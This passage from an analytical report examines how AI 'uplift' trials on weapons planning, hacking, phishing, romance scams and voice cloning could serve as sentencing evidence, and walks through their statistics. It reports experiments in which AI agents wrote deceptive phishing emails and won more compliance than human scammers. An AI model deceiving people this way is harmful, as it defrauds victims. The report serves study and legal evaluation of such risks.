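### The proxy task and its score

The proxy task has to be safe and still resemble the crime. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, add that it should be so hard that almost nobody can complete it without AI. If most people succeed anyway, AI has little room to improve their results. In their own pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of the five people without AI eventually completed the task, so by this standard it was too easy. (The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which blurs the comparison.)

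This advice is reasonable for studying how AI helps, but it creates a problem for a court. Choosing a task that people can hardly do without AI makes a large risk ratio very likely. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making a task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabeled samples. A defense lawyer could fairly object that the resulting number reflects the obstacles the researchers chose, unless the defendant faced similar ones.

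A trial also tests only one route to a harmful result, and often only part of that route. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so their result does not show how much AI would help someone find the money, materials or room. An interviewee said that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others.

Vaccaro and colleagues would require evidence that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest, for example, that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in how well people do. A proxy that barely passed would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers still could not check whether performance on the safe tasks predicts performance on the harmful one.

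Scoring is easiest when an instrument can do it. Hong and colleagues had couriers collect samples labeled with code numbers, and the staff who tested them did not know who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues had to rely on judgment because nobody could carry out the plans. At least four specialists scored each plan without knowing which group it came from, and another joined them if two scores were far apart. Hiding the group prevents deliberate favoritism, but a bad plan may still score higher because AI made it read well. The guidelines warn about scores that rise with fluency or length when the underlying ability does not.

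Researchers should also set the scoring rules in advance. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported the change. If they had known, they could have chosen a pass mark that gave the result they wanted.

### Three ways to report one result

The same scores can support very different statements about uplift. In this invented trial, 20 people attempt a ten-step task, 10 with AI and 10 without.

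| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steps each person completed | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 10 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 10, 10, 10 |
| Average number of steps | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| People who completed all ten | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| People who completed at least six | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If success means completing all ten steps, the risk ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, and the risk difference is 20 percentage points. The ratio of average scores is 6.5 divided by 5.0, or 1.3. A prosecutor could truthfully say that AI tripled the chance of success, and the defense that it raised the average score by 30%.

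The risk ratio also depends on the pass mark. If six steps count as success, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, although everyone's work is the same and the risk difference is still 20 points. Similarly, in the Los Alamos pilot, three of five people with AI and one of five without it succeeded on the first attempt, a risk ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the figures were four and three, and the ratio was 1.3.

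For a crime that does harm only if every step works, the relevant measure is the success rate. The risk ratio is then the number of times AI multiplies the expected harm, if the number of victims and the loss to each stay the same. The risk difference is the number of extra successes per hundred attempts. An average score is relevant only if partial progress is itself dangerous. Zhang and colleagues reported that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on a set of biology problems. That figure compares test scores, so it does not mean that a crime would be four times as likely to succeed.

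The researchers must also decide whose results to count, and that choice can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Among the people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and chance alone would produce that lead 2.5% of the time, which is below the threshold.

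The guidelines favor counting everyone the researchers assigned to a group, because the people who stay may differ from those who leave. Dropping those who leave gives up some of the protection of random assignment, though a prosecutor might plausibly argue that an offender who finished the job resembles the people who stayed. Neither result would meet the guidelines' 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about AI. The guidelines relax that threshold for repeats of earlier studies and for very large trials registered in advance, and they advise researchers to call weaker evidence "suggestive" instead of sorting every result into significant and non-significant.

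### Why a trial can miss a real effect

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose 5% of people can complete a task without AI and 10% can complete it with AI, doubling the success rate. A trial with ten participants puts five in each group. The chance that all five without AI fail is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the chance that all five with AI fail is 0.90⁵, or 59%. The product is 46%, so nearly half of such trials would end without a success in either group.

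A hundred participants are not enough either. If AI doubles the success rate, researchers with 50 people in each group can expect two or three successes without AI and five with it, but chance often produces a gap of that size. The AI group typically needs a lead of about six successes to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Only about 15% of such trials would show a lead that large, so the doubling would go undetected in the rest.

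The few trials that detect the doubling exaggerate it. The true difference is 5 percentage points, but with 50 people in each group, the smallest lead that can count as significant is four successes, or 8 points. A prosecutor who relies on one small trial with an impressive result should therefore expect a larger trial to find a smaller effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioral sciences, the effects are typically less than half as large as in the original studies.

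The number of participants needed to detect this doubling depends on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. The figures below are approximate.

| Significance threshold | Chance of detecting the doubling | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 870 |
| 5% | 95% | 1,440 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 1,480 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 2,200 |

Half of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had about 110 participants or fewer, and only three had more than 1,000. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer participants. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, which takes about 160 people at the same 5% baseline. A trial of that size would detect a doubling less than a quarter of the time. It would suit a company looking for a drastic change in what its users can do, but a court that cared about a doubling could learn little from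 a negative result.

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem despite careful planning. They expected 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 5 of 76 people completed it without AI and 4 of 77 with it. Taken at face value, the risk ratio of 0.79 means that AI made success slightly less likely. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures), which is nearly the same as a doubling of the success rate when successes are rare.

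"No significant uplift" therefore means that the trial did not establish an effect, not that there was none. A defense expert who presented this trial as proof that AI doesn't help would be overstating the result, and so would a prosecutor who quoted only the upper end of the interval.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift researchers should mostly give up on significance tests because people differ too much and laboratory trials will usually be too small. They recommend instead recording in detail where participants get stuck and how AI helps them. That is a good way to learn how uplift works, but it does not provide the rate a court would need to determine whether AI doubled the danger.

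### What the published account leaves out

A court can check these points only if the researchers report them. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers behind the other three did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports on their models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack.

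McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before proposing a checklist for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under the checklist, developers should state the exact model version, the safeguards in force during the test, the uncertainty in the results, and how they recruited any people used for comparison. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body should see it and confirm in the report that it has done so.

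STREAM would be useful to a court, but its first version covers only tests of the model alone on chemical and biological questions, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. It also assesses how fully developers report a test, not how good the test is.

The guidelines include a model sentence for stating a result, with blanks for the population, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For Hong and colleagues' main result, it would read roughly: "Among beginners in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models without safety filters changed the chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks by an estimated factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access without AI." Any broader claim needs more evidence. A lawyer could ask an expert witness to put every study into this form to see quickly how much each one differs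 from the case.

The guidelines also ask researchers to disclose any support from AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and stated that the funders had no authority over the design. These ties are not a reason to reject the trial, but opposing counsel would certainly ask about them.

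### How results age

Uplift trials go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by then newer models were available than the ones their participants had used. Unlike rerunning a benchmark, repeating an uplift trial requires new participants and often months of work. Users also improve with practice, so even a trial of the same model might produce a different result a year later.

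Both changes usually make an old trial understate what AI can do for someone now. If the trial also switched off the safeguards, it may overstate how much help an ordinary user would get. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out. The comparison group also becomes more capable as search engines and free models improve, so the newest model's advantage may shrink even while everyone can do more.

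Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with a formula based on earlier trials. This prediction could help a company decide when it needs a new trial, but it would be weak evidence at sentencing. The formula would be based on few trials, and Hong and colleagues found no clear improvement in the laboratory even though they chose their models partly for high benchmark scores.

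A court should judge whether a trial is out of date by the date of the crime, because the defendant could only use models that existed then. If someone committed a crime in July 2025 with one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial and was sentenced in 2027, that trial would fit the case better than a trial of a 2027 model, which would probably overstate the help this defendant received.

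## What uplift studies have found for weapons, hacking and fraud

The measured effect depends on the type of crime and on whether participants write a plan or carry one out. People with AI have often written better weapons plans than people with only the internet, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, the AI group completed the main tasks no more often than the internet-only group. In phishing experiments, AI at first wrote worse emails than human experts but matched them within about a year. There is much less evidence on whether AI makes people better hackers.

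### Planning a biological or chemical attack

The early studies found little or no effect. RAND researchers randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then rated how viable the plans were. According to Gupta and colleagues, if the language model had no effect, a difference at least as large as RAND's would still occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But with 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it tested models from the summer of 2023.

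OpenAI's early 2024 study of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes this as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant.

Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. *Indicator Human uplift trials* lists no such trial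 for the six other companies it compares.

Those figures are ratios of average scores. The internet group earned about 25% of the available points, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Plans written with Opus 4 therefore scored about two and a half times as high, on average, as the internet group's plans. They were not necessarily two and a half times as likely to work, because a plan that earns 63% of the points may still contain a mistake that ruins it. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to the stricter safety rating Anthropic gave Opus 4.

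Gupta and colleagues ran Amazon's far larger trial, with 527 people. Before Amazon added safeguards, they found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and none for biological or nuclear plans.

The Amazon results also show that a chatbot can give good answers without providing uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones. Yet the chemical plans were scientifically no better than those of people who had only a search engine. Even if a prosecutor proves that a model gave the defendant expert advice, the defendant might have done as well without it.

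### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Two trials published in February 2026 used many of the same models, from mid-2025, and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues reported that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer.

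On a test of practical virology questions, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts working without AI scored 22.2%, but they had at most half an hour per question, while the beginners had much longer for some tasks. The results for short written questions come from only ten people without a scientific background, who answered a large number of questions, alternating between AI and no AI. The other 47 participants worked on coding and longer problems.

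In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, only nine of the 153 beginners completed the main sequence of tasks, too few to compare the groups usefully. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range if the model is right.

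On this estimate, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helped at all. The chance that it at least doubled the success rate is about 13%, by a rough calculation from the interval. The trial is therefore decent evidence of a modest benefit, but rather poor evidence that AI doubled the success rate.

AI also helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and at 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. AI helped most with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Such partial progress could matter if an offender has more than eight weeks.

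### Why written tasks show larger effects

A language model can do much of a written task itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 80% of participants with AI said it had given them direct answers to key questions, and their responses often contained text written by the model. A participant can hand in a correct written answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory the participant still has to understand the instructions and follow them by hand.

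Beginners also have trouble recognizing bad advice. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes in a cloning task that required analyzing genetic sequences. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. When Romero-Severson and colleagues were preparing their pilot at Los Alamos, an early version of the chatbot kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

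Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. AI adds less when the main obstacle is manual skill, and it also adds less when people already have the information they need. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one of their long tasks. The group without AI scored 58% on it and the group with AI 53%, so the usual advantage disappeared. (A missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task.)

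Part of the contrast between the planning and laboratory results may be statistical. Suppose AI raises the chance that a beginner writes a sound plan from 20% to 60%, but only 10% of beginners can carry out a sound plan, with or without AI. The chance of both writing and completing the plan then rises from 2% to 6%. AI triples both success rates, but the increase is 40 percentage points for writing the plan and 4 for writing and completing it. A trial with 75 people in each group would easily detect the first increase and usually miss the second. The laboratory results therefore do not prove that the benefit disappears when people move from planning to laboratory work.

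For a study to help a court, the type of task it tested has to match the crime. Results from written tasks are more relevant to a crime that is mostly writing, such as an email scam, than to one that requires a laboratory. Even if police stopped a weapons plot at the planning stage, a better plan is evidence of extra danger only if someone could have carried it out.

### Trials of newer models

Developers have tested much stronger models since then, mostly in small trials that graded written work. In Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted the critical errors in each protocol. There were 18 possible kinds, and any one of them would make the procedure fail.

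The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people who had only the internet. Ten people using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, while ten using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been less helpful than Opus 4.5. Results from small groups vary a lot, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days rather than three.

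Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical errors. If success means a procedure that would work, the success rate was zero with or without AI, even though the protocols written with AI were better. A court would have to decide whether being closer to success counts as more dangerous, which can't be determined from an average error count.

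In June 2026, Anthropic reported "significant uplift" from a later model, Mythos 5, in a trial on chemical weapons. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. The company gave no effect size, and one unusually good or bad chemist in the comparison group of three could have changed the result considerably. Five teams that used Mythos 5 to plan biological attacks reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

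The same report describes a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, reported in September, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs. These exercises suggest that AI can replace much specialist knowledge, but they don't measure uplift, because every team had AI.

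Instead, Anthropic asked people to estimate what the teams would have done without AI. Graders of the June exercise estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes 15 working days for a November exercise with a newer model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The tasks differed, so the drop from 72.5 to 15 does not mean that AI had become less useful. In 27 of 32 responses across two scenarios, participants in the November exercise said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

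Participants are not reliable judges of how much AI helps them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. A defendant's statement that "I could never have done this without the chatbot" is open to the same doubt.

Some new trials compare one AI model with another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial by the developer Reflection, in which ten beginners wrote a plan with its Beam model and ten with Kimi K3, a rival. The report concludes that neither model offers beginners material uplift. But both groups used AI, so the comparison can show only whether Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers. It can't show how either group would have done with a search engine, unless the plans were so poor that nobody could have done worse.

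Studies that measure uplift against internet access alone may become rarer as models improve. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applies safeguards on that assumption. According to its September report, the company may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once those safeguards are in place. This is reasonable for a developer that has already decided to apply safeguards, but it leaves courts with less evidence about the models defendants are most likely to use. In a review of Anthropic's September findings, MCNAIR urged the company to expand its trials with people.

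More laboratory evidence may come. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of hands-on skill.

### Hacking

Meta ran one of the few published hacking trials with human participants for its 2024 report on Llama 3. In the trial, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither the novices nor the experts completed significantly more of the attack with the model's help.

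Everyone used the AI in the second round, after some practice, so the design should, if anything, have made AI look better than it was. But the model is now more than two years old, and Vaccaro and colleagues list Meta's work among studies with problems such as small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods. The trial would be weak evidence that AI made no difference in a recent break-in.

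Evidence about newer models comes mainly from tests of the models alone. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A judge cannot tell from such a rating how much a model raises a particular kind of person's chance of success.

Tests of the model alone are more useful for hacking than for laboratory work, because software can carry out an entire computer crime. Suppose a model alone breaks into 40 of 100 test networks. A beginner who hands it the whole job can expect to do about as well. If beginners with only internet search break into 2 of the 100, researchers can estimate a large uplift without a trial of people using the model. They still have to measure the beginners' success rate without the model, which a benchmark does not provide. The test networks also have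 to resemble real ones, where an administrator may notice the attack and shut it down.

Neither number is a good measure of how much the model helps an experienced hacker. The model might save an expert weeks of work without making the break-in more likely, or it might let the expert attack many more companies. A test that counts successful break-ins by the model working alone measures neither effect.

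### Phishing, scams and persuasion

Volunteers act as offenders in weapons trials but as victims in most fraud experiments, where researchers send them different types of messages and count how many people fall for each. One advantage of the fraud experiments is that a click on a link in a test email is much closer to the real crime than a written plan is to a working weapon. But comparing messages doesn't show how many good ones an ordinary person could produce.

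Fredrik Heiding and colleagues have run the best-known phishing experiments. In 2023, they sent emails to 112 people and found that phishing emails by GPT-4 worked better than generic ones but clearly worse than ones written by experts. The share of people who clicked the link was 19% to 28% for the generic emails, 30% to 44% for GPT-4's, and 69% to 79% for emails that the researchers wrote by hand using a set of rules about human psychology.

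By late 2024 the gap had closed. Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues built a tool that researched each target online and wrote a personalized email, with no human involvement. They tested it on 101 people in four groups.

| Type of email | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

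The uplift depends almost entirely on what the sender would have done without AI. AI raises the click rate by 42 percentage points, from 12% to 54%, for someone who would otherwise have sent the generic email (a risk ratio of 4.5), but doesn't change it for an expert (a risk ratio of 1). These estimates are rough. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, so an observed click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

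An expert may still gain a lot, because the tool can research and write to many more people in the same time. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. The estimate is based on labor costs and click rates, so it depends on assumptions about what happens after the click. But it accounts for the number of people reached, which a comparison of click rates leaves out.

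In 2025, Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for at least one. This shows that the emails can deceive people in a group that fraudsters often target. The experiment did not compare them with emails written by people, so it does not measure uplift.

Fraud that depends on a long conversation may be a better test of what AI adds. Gilad Gressel and colleagues studied romance scams, in which the offender builds a victim's trust for weeks before asking for money. In their week-long experiment, participants chatted with an AI agent and with human operators without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the humans, a risk ratio of about 2.6. Agreeing to a request in a study is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, so the ratio may not be the same for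 requests for money.

Research on cloned voices has mostly tested whether people notice them. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that listeners took an AI clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results support a claim that the grandmother in a cloned-voice scam could not have been expected to notice. They don't show how much the clone raised her chance of paying, compared with a caller who used an ordinary voice and blamed a bad line, a trick that already worked before voice cloning existed.

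The strongest recent evidence on persuasion comes from legitimate tasks. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is closer to fraud than most persuasion research because people gave real money. However, a charity's donors may check whether it exists, and a fraudster has to keep the victim from making that kind of check.

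These studies support the claim that AI can make an unskilled fraudster's messages several times as effective and can replace skilled human persuaders. They are weaker evidence about a defendant who was already good at deceiving people, unless the prosecution argues that AI increased the number of victims.

### The crimes that courts sentence

Fraud has for years been one of the four most commonly sentenced federal crimes, along with immigration, drug and firearms offenses. Federal judges sentence thousands of people for it every year, and they sentence most hackers under the same guideline. Cases involving biological or chemical weapons are very rare, and the weapons in those that reach court tend to be crude. In 2023, for example, a judge sentenced Pascale Ferrier to nearly 22 years for mailing letters containing homemade ricin, a plant poison, to Donald Trump and law enforcement officials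 in Texas. A trial of whether AI helps biologists write a virology protocol has little bearing on a case like that.

The most careful uplift trials concern crimes that courts almost never see, because AI developers worry most about rare events that could kill thousands. Fraud experiments are smaller and seldom compare an offender who has AI with one who doesn't. Courts would use an AI enhancement most in fraud cases, where the research is thinnest, although it would be easier to do. A researcher could give volunteers a fixed number of hours to write test scams, with or without AI, send the messages to people who had agreed to take part, and count the clicks. This would measure how persuasive the messages were and how many people each volunteer could reach.

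Nearly all existing studies measure the chance of success or something related to it. The Amazon trial also covered casualties and interception by security forces, but only through experts' estimates.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Part of danger measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Teams with AI and with internet only | No significant difference (p = 0.64) | Chance of success, as judged by experts |
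| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 and internet only | Up to 0.88 points out of 10, not significant | Accuracy of written answers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude and internet only | Average scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high | Quality of written plans |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI and internet only | Accuracy about 5% to just over 17% | Knowledge needed for success |
| Hong and colleagues | AI and internet only | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Success at laboratory work |
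| Gupta and colleagues | AI and internet only | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Success, casualties and interception, as judged by experts |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude and internet only | Fewer critical errors, no complete protocol | Quality of written protocols |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two AI models | No material uplift reported | Quality of written plans |
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3 and internet only | No significant uplift | Progress through a hacking challenge |
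| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | AI, expert and generic emails | 54%, 54% and 12% clicked | Chance of deceiving each person |
| Gressel and colleagues | AI and human operators | 46% and 18% complied | Trust and compliance |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned and real voices | About 80% heard the same speaker | Chance that a victim notices the fake |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI and professional canvassers | Nearly three times as effective | Persuasion to give money |

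## From an average effect to one defendant

Even a large, well-run uplift trial on exactly the right crime would measure an average effect. It might show that AI raised the success rate among thousands of volunteers from 4% to 10%, but the defendant was not one of them. Courts have faced this problem for decades in lawsuits over illnesses and birth defects allegedly caused by drugs or chemicals, because the best evidence in those cases also comes from studies of other people.

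### General and specific causation

Lawyers in toxic-injury cases distinguish general causation, which is whether a thing can produce an effect in a population, from specific causation, which is whether it produced the effect in the case before the court. "AI helps beginners break into networks" is a claim about general causation. It can be true even if the specific claim "this beginner got in because of AI" is false.

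This difference decided a case about Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women took between 1957 and 1982. Two children with limb defects sued the manufacturer. Most of their experts would testify only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" such defects. Judge Kozinski (1995), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, held that the children had to prove that the drug caused their own defects, not just some birth defects. One expert did testify that Bendectin caused the children's defects, but the court excluded his testimony because he could not explain how he had ruled out other possible causes.

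Federal judges can read about this kind of evidence in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025). Its *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) explains how an expert applies research to one patient. The expert establishes how much of the substance the person absorbed and when, considers what else could have caused the disease, and compares all this with the studies. In an AI case, the exposure would be the information the defendant got from the model. The other possible causes would include the defendant's own skill, online guides and any accomplices.

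Eaton and colleagues also warn against using regulatory limits as proof of causation. Regulators build in a margin to protect sensitive people, so someone exposed above the limit was not necessarily harmed. The same warning applies to an AI developer's risk threshold, because it is a precaution that covers all of a model's users.

Uplift researchers can assign AI at random, which gives their trials an advantage over most of the research in toxic-injury cases. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that researchers cannot ethically give people a suspected poison, so epidemiologists mostly observe people who have already encountered it. Those people may differ from everyone else in other ways, a problem that random assignment removes within an uplift trial. But the volunteers in an uplift trial have not committed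 the crime, whereas epidemiologists study people who have the disease.

### Why courts look for a doubled risk

California law required the children to show that Bendectin more likely than not caused their defects. Limb defects occur in about 1 birth per 1,000 without the drug, so Kozinski wanted evidence of more than 2 per 1,000 among women who had taken it.

Suppose 10,000 pregnant women take a drug, and 10 of their babies would have had the defect anyway. If 20 babies have it, the drug accounts for 10 of the 20, or half. If 30 babies have it, the drug accounts for 20 of the 30, or two thirds. Nobody can tell which babies those are, so each of the 30 has the same two-thirds chance of being one of them. The general formula, where RR is the risk ratio, is:

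share of cases due to the drug = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Risk ratio | Share due to the drug |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

A ratio of exactly 2 gives even odds, so "more likely than not" requires a ratio above 2. The Reference Manual's first edition gave the same threshold in 1994, and defense lawyers quickly adopted it, according to Tortini, a blog on injury litigation.

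The same arithmetic applies to crimes. If 10% of people succeed with AI and 4% succeed without it, the risk ratio is 2.5, and about six of every ten successes with AI would not have happened without it. A court that knew only that the defendant used AI, succeeded, and resembled the people in the trial could find it 60% likely that the defendant would have failed without AI.

Few real results would get a prosecutor that far. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for their laboratory tasks was a risk ratio of 1.42, so 30% of the successes with AI would be attributable to it. In the phishing experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on the AI's emails and 12% on generic ones, which gives a share of 78%. But each group had about 25 people, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.5, which would reduce the share to a third.

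The rule will be unfair to somebody wherever courts draw the line, as Kozinski admitted in a footnote. If a drug raises the risk by half, it has injured a third of the affected children, and none of them can win damages. If courts let every affected child win damages, most of the money goes to children the drug did not injure. Under the same rule at sentencing, a ratio of 3 would mean extra prison time for every successful offender who used AI, including the third who would have succeeded without it.

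### The probability that AI was necessary

Kozinski went further and wrote that a ratio below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". That does not follow from the numbers. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) work out what such data can establish about a single case. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here, it is the chance that someone who used AI and succeeded would have failed without it.

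A trial cannot directly measure AI's effect on one person, because each volunteer works either with AI or without it, and nobody sees what the same person would have done in the other group. The table shows three ways that 100 people could produce the same result, 10% success with AI and 4% without.

| What each person would do | AI never spoils a success | AI spoils some | AI spoils all |
|---|---|---|---|
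| Succeed with or without AI | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Succeed only with AI | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fail either way | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Successes with AI that needed it | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In every column, 10 people succeed if they all have AI and 4 succeed if none of them do. The probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 60% to 100%. A larger trial would estimate the 10% and 4% success rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

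Tian and Pearl give the two ends of the range as formulas:

lower bound = (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) ÷ success rate with AI

upper bound = the smaller of the success rate with AI and the failure rate without AI ÷ success rate with AI

The lower bound is (10 − 4) ÷ 10, or 60%, the same share as the doubling rule gives. (If AI lowers the success rate, the lower bound is zero.) The upper bound uses the failure rate because anyone who needed AI would have failed without it. Here 96% would have failed without AI, and that group could include all ten who succeeded with it, so the upper bound is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%.

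Both bounds assume that the people who used AI would have done as well without it as the people who did not use it. Random assignment makes this true inside a trial, apart from chance. To turn the range into a single figure of 60%, a court must also assume that AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded alone. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) cautions that it may not hold in practice.

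There is good reason to think AI makes some attempts fail that would have succeeded without it. A beginner who would have found a sound guide on the web may follow a chatbot's bad advice instead. This possibility helps the prosecution. If AI ruined some attempts and the overall success rate still rose from 4% to 10%, then AI must have been necessary for more than 60% of the successes. A defense lawyer who emphasizes how often the model misleads people could therefore raise that estimate.

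AI can be necessary to deceive a particular person even when it doesn't raise the average success rate of phishing. In Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' experiment, the AI's emails and the human experts' emails each deceived 54% of recipients, so the ratio was 1. But the two kinds of email may not deceive the same people. Among those who clicked on the AI's email, the share who would have ignored the expert's could be anywhere from 0% to 85% (46 ÷ 54).

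If the groups are comparable, a ratio above 2 shows that AI was probably necessary, but a lower ratio does not show that it was unnecessary. Tian and Pearl call the courts' practice "conservative" for this reason. A prosecutor whose only evidence is a ratio of 1.4 has still not met the burden of proof.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), a study built around litigation over a withdrawn drug, similarly finds that even the best possible data on a drug's effects leave only a range for the individual case. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, traces the difficulty to two kinds of problem that need different reasoning. Predicting what will happen if people get the drug, or the AI model, is a problem of "effects of causes", while explaining something that has already happened, which is usually a court's job, is a problem of "causes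 of effects".

### Scores and impossible crimes

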